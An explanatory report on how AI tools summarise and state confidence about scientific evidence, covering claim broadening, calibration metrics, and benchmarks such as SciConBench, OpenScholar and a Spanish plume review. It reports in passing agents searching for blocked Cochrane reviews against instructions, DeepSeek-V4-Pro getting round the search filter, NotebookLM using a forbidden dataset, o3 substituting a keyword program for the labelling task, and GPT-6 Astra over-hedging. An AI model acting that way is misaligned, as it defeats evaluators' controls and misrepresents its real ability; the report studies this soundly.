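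Another possible cause of broadened claims is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters may prefer confident answers that seem to apply to everyone, which would teach the model to leave out a finding's limits. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then an unfinished preview, broadened claims less than ChatGPT-4o. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a finished product, broadened them less than either. Testing the idea properly would require training the same model with different rewards and comparing the summaries.

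Summaries might also lose qualifiers because they have to be short. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that brevity is not the full explanation, because the human summaries were shorter relative to the source and still had more modifiers per noun.

A model may also widen a claim because it never saw the qualifiers. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was typically an extract of under 600 characters. To test this cause, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

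| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Having the documents helped a little, so the problem is partly that the models don't see the qualifiers. The combination more than halved smoothing in both models. The reports became longer. In the example Singha Roy and colleagues give, the report kept its main message and the model added the missing alternatives.

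### When models become too cautious

Such instructions can make models understate claims. In a small test with 16 sets of papers, *CalBrief* (2026) found that explicit rules for matching conclusions to evidence made the conclusions systematically too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 per cent of the original claims and retracted another 8 per cent. It retracted claims just as often when the request mentioned only scientific accuracy, but almost never when asked to polish the text.

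Two PhD students checked some of these revisions against the full papers. Most of the retractions they examined were justified, but they agreed that 36 of 60 added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. Asking for accuracy made summaries broader in 2025, but it may now make some current models hedge too much. This is a guess, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising a paper.

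For a single paper, a reader can upload the full text to a model and ask who took part, what the researchers compared, how large the difference was and how long it lasted. This is the nearest equivalent to the remedy that worked. Nobody has measured the effect of this exact request, but the reader can check each answer against the paper. Asking a model whether its summary overstates the paper is less reliable. In tests for *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning papers into policy briefs, models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported.

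## Stating how confident to be

Readers may be unsure how far to trust a summary even if it keeps every qualifier. An AI tool may express its confidence as a word such as "probably", a rating or a percentage. Researchers can test these statements of confidence if they have many claims that they already know to be true or false.

### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability curve, researchers sort a system's claims by stated confidence, often into ten bins (0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and so on). For each bin, they plot the share of claims that turned out true against the average stated confidence. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, because fewer claims were true than the system's stated confidence implied.

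Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between confidence and truth:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |c − t|

Here n is the number of claims in a bin, N the total across all bins, c the average stated confidence in the bin, and t the share of its claims that are true.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system gives 90 per cent to each of 100 claims, and 60 of them hold. Its score is

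0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

If the overconfident system had given 60 per cent each time, it would have scored 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Its actual score was worse than 0.25, which is the score for giving 50 per cent every time and requires no knowledge of the subject.

If a share q of the claims hold and a system always gives p as its confidence, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest (best) when p equals q, so the system can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence.

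Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. A system that gives 60 per cent confidence to each of 100 claims, of which 60 are true, is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell the true claims from the false ones. Suppose another system gives 90 per cent to 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 30 per cent to the other 50, of which 15 are true. It is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.15 rather than 0.24 (lower is better) because it also separates the stronger claims from the weaker ones. Forecasters call this ability resolution.

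### When nobody knows the answer

All these measures require knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows this for contested claims, so researchers compare a tool's confidence with something else.

One substitute is a GRADE rating, although careful reviewers can disagree about it. Another is expert opinion, as shown by a survey or an official assessment. But experts can all be wrong. Doctors widely prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeat after heart attacks, believing the drugs saved lives, until a placebo-controlled trial found that they increased deaths.

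A later trial like that one comes closer to the truth, but it may take years. By then a model may have been trained on the result, so testers can mistake memory for judgement, a problem researchers call leakage.

Replications, in which researchers repeat a study with new data, are quicker to organise. In the SCORE programme, teams tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. By the most common criterion, 49 per cent succeeded, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). But *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions of success to the same results and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The typical effect was also less than half its original size, so even a finding that replicates may matter less than the original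 paper implied.

### Words, ratings and percentages

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, expresses certainty on two scales. Its confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and authors choose a level by weighing how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree, as *ClimateX* (2023) explains. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability over 90 per cent, "likely" over 66 per cent and "unlikely" under 33 per cent.

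The 40 vitamin D trials show how the ways of stating confidence differ. A rough calculation from their pooled result gave a 97 per cent chance of some benefit, but only a 30 per cent chance that vitamin D spares at least two people in every hundred.

| Form | What a tool could say about vitamin D and respiratory infections | What gives the words their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE wording | "Probably reduces the risk" | Reviewers' rating of the evidence |
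| IPCC likelihood | "Very likely to reduce the risk", "unlikely to spare two people in a hundred" | A published range of probabilities |
| Percentage | "97 per cent", "30 per cent" | The number and the exact claim |
| Verbal hedge | "Research suggests it may help" | The reader's own sense of the words |

Readers often misinterpret the words the IPCC uses for probability. Fordham University describes an experiment in which more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries read sentences from an IPCC report. Only a small minority took "very likely" to mean over 90 per cent, and most put it at around 70 per cent. They also overestimated the low probabilities. A tool could therefore use these words with perfect calibration and still leave readers too confident or not confident enough.

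Printing the numbers beside the words helped, but still only 40 per cent of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma report for the news site SciDev.Net. David Budescu, who led the study, suspected that some people's own views of the climate had influenced their answers. In advice published by the IPCC (2016), he proposed always pairing a word with a range, and letting authors narrow the range where the data allow, as in "likely (65–75%)".

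*The effects of quality of evidence communication*, a paper on COVID-19 information, reviews earlier research and reports that expressing uncertainty as a numerical range often has only very small effects on readers' trust. It also notes that researchers know less about how the public responds to ratings of evidence quality, such as GRADE's. Readers who have never seen the GRADE scale can't know that "probably reduces" and "may reduce" stand for different ratings.

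An ordinary hedge is even vaguer, because no published scale defines it. Percentages are the clearest way to state confidence, but only if the tool's output shows exactly which claim the number applies to.

### How often high confidence is justified

*Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) gives the best estimate of how often medical evidence is strong enough to say flatly that a treatment works. The study used a random 35 per cent of the Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and March 2021. These contained 1,567 interventions that reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care, and whose evidence they had rated with GRADE.

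Only 158 of the interventions, or about one in ten, had high-certainty evidence for the first main outcome listed. For 87 of them (5.6 per cent of the total), the result was also significantly favourable and the reviewers judged the treatment effective. Another 31 interventions had high-certainty evidence for a different main outcome. Among the rest, the best rating for any outcome was moderate for 472, low for 533 and very low for 373. More than half of all the interventions therefore had no evidence rated above low certainty.

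The full title of Howick and colleagues' paper would be false without the words "according to high quality evidence". They did not find that most treatments fail. A treatment with moderate-certainty evidence probably works about as well as its reviewers estimate. The sample also left out comparisons between two active treatments, and reviewers may tend to choose questions that are still open. Howick and colleagues add that GRADE itself may be unreliable.

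The figures still give a rough test for overconfidence. If a tool answered all 1,567 questions with "this treatment reduces the risk", its wording would match both the reviewers' conclusion and their certainty only 87 times. Evidence on safety was even thinner. Reviewers had quantified harms for only 37 per cent of the interventions, so "no known side effects" may just mean that nobody has quantified them.

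### Confidence in medical answers

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the confidence a model states when asked matches its accuracy. The team took 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, had GPT-4 reword each one twice, and put all 1,965 versions to 12 models. Each model had to divide 100 per cent of confidence among the four options. The table shows results for five of the models.

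| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Across all 12 models, average confidence was 76.1 per cent for right answers and 74.4 per cent for wrong ones. Weaker models tended to be more confident than stronger ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but a user could barely tell from its confidence in each answer which ones to doubt.

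*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, suggests that a model learns from its training text what confidence sounds like, but not how reliable confident statements are. These results fit that explanation, but they may not apply to literature reviews by current models, because the 12 models are now several generations old and exam questions have known answers that textbooks agree on.

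### Matching the experts' confidence

The IPCC's reports print a confidence level after many statements, which allows a test closer to contested science. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the levels from 300 statements and asked models to restore them, choosing from "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". Guessing at random would get 25 per cent right. Three college-educated people without climate training got 36.2 per cent, and the best model answering without looking anything up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 48.7 per cent. Nearly all the models overstated the IPCC's confidence on average, especially for statements the IPCC had rated low or medium.

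Some of the models' success may have come from the phrasing of the statements. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 individually and, when pressed, wrote a short program that assigned confidence levels based on certain words, such as medium confidence for "suggest". The program labelled 40.7 per cent of them correctly without using any climate science.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its score rose to 89.3 per cent. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by access to evidence than by reasoning ability. But the IPCC's reports and their confidence labels are free online, so the model could have gained much of the improvement by looking up the labels. The result suggests that a tool with search can often find an expert panel's rating where one exists, but it is weak evidence of how well the tool would handle questions that no panel has rated.

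Letting a model reason for longer made it more overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the experts' confidence by 6 per cent with no reasoning and by 21.3 per cent with a moderate amount. Its accuracy rose slightly with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7 per cent with more, and returned to its original level at the maximum. The test used only 300 statements, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but overconfidence also grew in a second test, in which the model guessed how an international agency had classified possible causes of cancer. Both tests used a single model from 2025.

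### Judging fresh evidence

Newer models have a different problem in a test where the answer isn't printed in a report. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, 2026) turned published biology data into hypotheses such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". They held back the experiment that directly tested each hypothesis and showed the model up to 16 related results. The model gave the probability that the hypothesis was true.

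GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had some ability to rank the hypotheses. Given a random true hypothesis and a random false one, GPT-5.6 Sol would give the true one the higher probability about 74 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 about 75 per cent. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent. On average, the probabilities they gave were lower than the share of hypotheses that were true.

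That caution was partly excusable, because most genes don't respond to most drugs, whereas the researchers had made exactly half of the hypotheses true. When they told the models to start from a probability of 50 per cent, calibration improved modestly but the ranking got worse. The models also changed their probabilities by more than individual results warranted, and the order of the results affected their answers.

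Lacombe and colleagues found that models were overconfident, while Igoe and colleagues found that models gave probabilities that were too low. The tasks and models differ too much to show whether newer models have become more cautious. Because the error can go either way, a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's stated confidence.

### Predicting replications

People can forecast replications fairly well. In the SCORE programme, where about half of the findings replicated, two methods of pooling human forecasts were right 76 and 78 per cent of the time. Three automated systems did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' scores matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but did not distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. An automated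 system's confidence scores can therefore be similar to experts' overall and still be high for the wrong findings.

In 2025 the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that helped run SCORE, started a competition in which teams used automated methods to estimate each claim's probability of replicating. The figures below come from the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The last column compares the fifth of claims that scored highest with the fifth that scored lowest.

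| Round | Claims | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Gap in replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 32 points |

Before the second round, teams could train their systems on the results of the first, and the systems improved greatly. The third round used claims from research on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated. The systems still ranked the claims fairly well, but the claims they scored highest replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had grown used to the higher replication rates of earlier rounds. A system calibrated on one set of claims can be poorly calibrated on the next, though 41 claims are too few for a firm conclusion.

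In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the original effects appeared in the simulated answers. The best model scored 77 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but 14 studies are too few to show whether the method works.

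Adding human judgment to machine forecasts may improve them. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) set up markets in which people and trained software agents bet on whether 30 findings would replicate. The mixed markets matched or beat agent-only markets in most fields, but not in marketing or education.

### An audit of confident answers

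Members of the public rarely ask for a probability; they judge the tone of the reply. An April 2026 audit in *BMJ Open* examined chatbot replies on topics where misinformation is common. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions each in February 2025. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

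Two experts in each topic rated the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6 per cent of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6 per cent that were highly problematic. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance and stem cells. One likely reason is that the last three topics have fewer large, good trials and many websites promoting diets, supplements and stem-cell clinics.

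The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only twice. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. If half of the answers are problematic and nearly all sound certain, a reader can't use tone to tell which ones are problematic.

But the 50 per cent rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. They tested only five chatbots, all now well out of date. "Problematic" covers incomplete answers and false balance as well as errors. The audit didn't measure calibration, since nobody asked the chatbots how sure they were.

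Tests with other questions give lower rates. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study of patients' requests for medical advice, in which the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, newer chatbots answered questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, none of them from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The reviewers found no harmful advice. One wrist injury is a much narrower and less contested subject than nutrition, so improvements in chatbots between 2025 and 2026 explain at most part of the difference.

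### Improving calibration

The simplest remedy is to correct a system's stated confidence afterwards. If its "90 per cent" claims hold 60 per cent of the time, a developer can make it display 60 per cent instead, which cuts the Brier score in the first example from 0.33 to 0.24. Igoe and colleagues found that this kind of correction made models nearly as well calibrated as a specially trained one. But it can't improve how the models rank hypotheses, and it requires a set of similar claims with known answers.

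Developers can also ask a model the same question several times, or ask several models, and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. This assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose three models each get 77 per cent of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they are right about 97 per cent of the time when all three agree. If they always make the same errors, that figure stays at 77 per cent.

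*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) shows how large the resulting overconfidence can be. Its method pools several models' answers, giving more weight to the models that seem reliable. The pool was right 76.9 per cent of the time, two points better than the best single model, but its average confidence was 99.1 per cent and its expected calibration error was 0.223. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. Disagreement is a more useful signal than agreement. The models that Yun and colleagues tested often changed their verdict when asked the same question twice, and a verdict that changes this way deserves little confidence.

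Less evidence supports asking a model for the opposing case. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, a similar instruction made one model much more accurate and another less accurate. Even when accuracy improves, a model may list good objections without changing its stated confidence.

Training has produced the clearest gains. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3, a fairly small open model, in several ways on thousands of hypotheses with known answers. One version received a reward of 1 − (p − o)² for each answer, where p was the probability it stated and o was 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. Stating its actual estimate therefore maximized its expected reward. The version with the best Brier score, a measure of error where lower is better, scored 0.177, compared with about 0.25 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It also ranked hypotheses better than they did. Reasoning before answering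 did not improve the trained model further.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept between 26 and 70 per cent of the performance of a model trained on all three. Its probabilities were still about the right size, but it had lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Training might teach a tool how cautious to be in general, but the tool would still need to know about school reform to judge a claim about it.

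A tool can also abstain when its confidence is low. In the second round of the replication contest, 55 per cent of all claims replicated, compared with about 78 per cent of those with scores in the top fifth. A tool that endorsed only those claims would be right much more often, but it would say nothing about the other four fifths. Abstaining helps only if confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The models tested by Omar and colleagues were nearly as confident when wrong as when right, so hiding their less confident answers would have removed many correct ones too.

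When Lacombe and colleagues gave models satirical headlines and nonsense sentences as a control, the models often replied "I don't know". They are worse at recognising a sensible question that the evidence can't settle, and in MedEvidence they were most often wrong when the right answer was "uncertain effect". For a contested claim, "I don't know" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the tool failed to find the answer or that researchers don't have one. It is worth the reader's time to keep looking only in the first case.

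## AI reviews compared with expert reviews

Most of the tests described so far examine a single step of a review. Three studies published in 2026 compared the finished product with expert work, and their main results seem to conflict. Scientists usually preferred answers from OpenScholar, a system that searches research papers, to answers by PhD students and postdocs. On SciConBench, a test built from Cochrane reviews, the best system scored 0.411 out of 1 when access to the published review was blocked. Two storm researchers found AI-written syntheses about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, largely accurate but saw little insight in them.

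### OpenScholar against an hour of expert work

OpenScholar splits its 45 million papers into about 234 million passages of up to 250 words. When someone asks a question, it retrieves the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question and adds papers from a keyword search and a web search. A second model then scores each passage's relevance to the question. Citation counts also affect the ranking, and no paper can supply more than three passages. For questions that need several papers, the model that writes the answer receives the top ten passages.

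That model writes a draft with citations, then up to three comments on how to improve it. If a comment points out missing material, the system searches again before the model revises the draft. Finally, the model adds citations to claims that need a source but lack one. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of the system in *OpenScholar*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper. One uses a small model trained for this job and the other uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

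Twelve PhD students and postdocs wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, then answered them using ordinary search tools and no AI. This took about 56 minutes per question. Sixteen experts, including these 12, then compared the human answers with the AI answers. Nobody judged answers to their own questions.

| System | AI answer preferred | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
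|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

OpenScholar's answers were also much longer than the experts'. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports averages of 706 and 1,447 words for the two versions and 424 for the experts. To see whether length explained the preference, Asai's team had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answer or called a tie in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the full-length answers. Length alone therefore explains little of that version's success. The team didn't repeat the test with the small model's answers, which had won by a smaller margin.

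A bigger problem is that the comparison hardly tested accuracy. The experts rated organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and they mentioned coverage most often in the explanations that the team analysed. They spent about five minutes on each comparison. Reading a 424-word answer and a 706-word answer at 240 words a minute takes almost that long, which leaves almost no time to open the sources. The results for GPT-4o without search suggest that this kind of judging can miss made-up sources. Experts preferred its answers to a human's in nearly a third of cases, although in a separate count, 79 to 95 per cent of the papers it cited didn't exist.

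The experts' answers also fell far short of systematic reviews. According to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), OpenScholar's developers say that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature. Still, few readers could get a specialist to spend even an hour on their question, so an hour of expert work is a reasonable comparison for them.

### SciConBench and the blocked review

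Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) set a much higher standard in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They turned the stated objectives of Cochrane reviews into questions and compared each AI answer with the reviewers' published conclusion. Their test, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026. For the main results, they used 268 reviews published after the training data of the main models ended, so those models couldn't have memorised them.

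A model with web access can still find the review and copy its conclusion, which is a form of leakage. Jung writes that agents searched for the Cochrane articles even though the researchers had told them not to. The team therefore ran each system twice, once with ordinary search tools and once with a filter that removed Cochrane's own pages, results with "Cochrane" or the review's name in the title, and results published after the review.

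One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the filter by recalling a review's identifier and requesting the article from another database. The researchers blocked that route, but some review findings probably still get through, for instance in news stories that paraphrase a review. The filter can also make the task unfairly hard because it rejects any web page containing the word "Cochrane", including the many medical papers that mention a search of Cochrane's database.

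To score an answer, one set of models breaks it into single facts. Another model labels each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is then:

precision = (share of facts supported) × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer covers, and suppose it covers half of them. The overall score, F1, combines the two:

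F1 = 2 × 0.54 × 0.50 / (0.54 + 0.50) = 0.52

The table shows the F1 scores of seven of the systems in the original test.

| System | No search | Search, review available | Search, review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 deep research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini deep research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
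| Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| Ai2's DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Every system did worse with the review blocked. The team also tested three of the models without any search. Compared with searching while the review was blocked, Claude scored almost the same without search, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini scored higher. In this test, then, search helped mainly when the systems could find the experts' own conclusion.

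In September 2026 the team tested seven newer models on 185 reviews, again with the reviews blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 and the others scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The questions differed from the first set but seem about as hard, because Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on part of the first set and 0.323 on the second. GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement on the earlier best of 0.337 is therefore probably real. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the largest share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions (48 per cent) but scored only 0.312, because the reviews didn't support most of the facts in its answers.

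### What a low score means

In the o3 agent's answers with the review blocked, 45 per cent of the facts were supported, 6 per cent were contradicted and 49 per cent were neither. A fact that is neither may be false, but it could also come from a trial that the reviewers left out. It may even appear in the review itself, because the judging model was given only the abstract and the plain-language summary. A score of 0.41 therefore does not mean that the answers were 59 per cent wrong.

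True background information therefore lowers the score. If the ten-fact answer above included ten more facts, all true but absent from the review, its precision would fall to 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and its F1 from 0.52 to 0.36. The formula also gives all contradictions the same weight, so getting the main finding backwards lowers the score no more than misstating a side effect.

The labels are uncertain too. Two doctors who compared 129 facts with the full reviews chose the same label for 69 per cent of the facts (kappa of 0.52). They agreed 83 per cent of the time on whether an answer covered a fact from the reviewers' conclusion. The judging model agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one doctor, though one doctor's label is not very reliable.

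No independent expert has taken the test. To check the scoring, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers, and these scored 0.95. Another expert team working from the same trials might stress other outcomes and score well below that, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.41 and 0.95 comes from worse work by the AI.

Some of the failures are clearly errors, though. The researchers read 30 answers closely and found three common problems, one of which was misjudging the strength of the evidence. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, prevents heart disease. The Cochrane reviewers had rated that evidence as low to very low certainty.

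Another problem was vagueness. Text generated by a Perplexity model stated that programmes for young children with obesity "consistently improve" activity, diet and knowledge, and meaningfully reduce body mass index. The expert reviewers had concluded that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life.

The third was getting the direction of an effect wrong, but the researchers' example is debatable. The o3 agent wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain. The Cochrane review says that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths and improve recovery. Both could be true, because the agent's statement is about one kind of surgery and the review covers clot removal more generally. A reader who saw only the agent's statement would still get the wrong impression of surgery overall.

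The team also went through 20 records of what the models had searched for, read and written. In 18 of them, the model made a mistake when drawing its conclusion, such as turning "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, or inventing an effect size that no source contained. The model searched badly or chose poor sources in only 6. The sample is small, but the pattern matches MedEvidence, in which models often drew incorrect conclusions from the relevant studies.

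### Tools that could have found the review

Blocking the review is a reasonable way to measure whether an AI system can do the reviewers' job. But someone with a health question wants the tool to find the existing review and report it faithfully, so the results with the review available matter more to them. Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to three tools that people already use, without blocking anything.

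| Tool | F1 | Facts that contradict the review | Answers with at least one such fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

The figures in the last column are high partly because the answers were long. An OpenEvidence answer contained nearly 30 facts on average. If each fact had an independent 3 per cent chance of contradicting the review, 60 per cent of 30-fact answers would contain at least one contradiction. Finding a contradiction in half of the answers therefore doesn't mean that half of the answers are wrong as a whole, but even one contradiction can be serious if it is about whether the treatment works.

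The 3 to 6 per cent figures are uncertain because the judging model's labels matched the doctors' final ones only about 83 per cent of the time. In the doctors' sample, 19 of 129 facts (15 per cent) contradicted the review, but those facts came from only 13 answers, too few to show whether the model missed contradictions elsewhere. The requests also differed from most people's because they specified the patients, treatment and outcomes and asked for a paragraph on strengths, limitations and contradictions. A shorter answer to an everyday question would contain fewer facts that could be wrong, but it would also have less room for caveats.

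The abstracts of these reviews are free online, and a tool that copied the reviewers' conclusion would score about 0.95. OpenEvidence and the o3 agent, the best performers when the review was available, scored just over half that. Their scores were lower partly because they added facts the review doesn't mention, but OpenEvidence also left out 48 per cent of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. In some of the records the researchers examined, the model had retrieved the Cochrane review, but its answer still expressed more certainty than the reviewers had.

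The blocked scores matter more for the many questions that no recent review covers, because the tool then has to work from the individual studies, as the reviewers would.

### The Spanish plume

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, followed one review, on the Spanish plume, from the search to the final synthesis. The term originally meant a layer of warm, dry air above moist air, which is associated with severe storms in western Europe. Researchers also use it for the wider weather pattern, and some apply it to the moist air underneath, so a good review has to identify these different meanings. Schultz and two colleagues had published such a review in 2025. It covered 102 articles containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Of these, 18 discussed the plume in substance and 84 mentioned it in passing.

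Five AI tools searched for these articles in July and August 2026. OpenAI's Codex, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, found 42. ChatGPT's deep research mode found 40, Gemini's deep research mode found 16, Claude Code found 15 and Claude's web version found 7. Together they found 57 different articles. No tool found more than 12 of the 18 substantial articles. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so its true total may be higher.

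Most of the missing articles were hard to access. The researchers logged in to their university library and repeated the search with Codex and Claude Code, the two agents that run on a computer. Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Logging in also got the agents past some sites that had blocked them, so subscription access may not explain the whole increase. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles in American Meteorological Society journals. These articles become free to read after a year, but the publisher's site had blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Most people have no university login, so their results will probably be closer to the lower figures.

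The researchers excluded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the public dataset behind the 2025 review despite an instruction not to.

Next, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM received all 102 articles to classify. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but Codex also classified 79 per cent of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77 per cent and Claude Code 40 per cent. A reader who relied on these classifications would greatly overestimate how much research has been done on the plume.

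The same three tools then wrote syntheses on ten themes. Two of the study's co-authors scored each synthesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written it. Reviewer A was Schultz, who had led the 2025 review, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on it. The table shows their average scores for accuracy and insight.

| Tool | Accuracy (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (A) | Insight (B) |
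|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers thought all three tools were more accurate than insightful, but they gave the same score only 24 per cent of the time. Reviewer A scored 0.94 points higher than B on average. A clearly preferred Claude Code's synthesis, while B's overall averages for the three tools were almost equal.

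The instructions may explain some of the low scores for insight, because they contained many rules against unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation. The study also had no human-written synthesis for B to score without knowing its origin, so it is unclear whether one would have scored higher or lower for insight. Each tool wrote only one synthesis, and a second attempt might have changed the ranking.

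The tools' clearest failure was overstating certainty. They were instructed not to describe anything as consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but their descriptions of areas of agreement all expressed more certainty than the literature justified, and NotebookLM's included the phrase "absolute consensus". One synthesis also described the plume as warm, moist air, repeating a mistake found in several of the articles. Checking those articles would not have exposed the mistake, so only a reader who knew the original definition could have caught it.

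### Why the three comparisons seem to disagree

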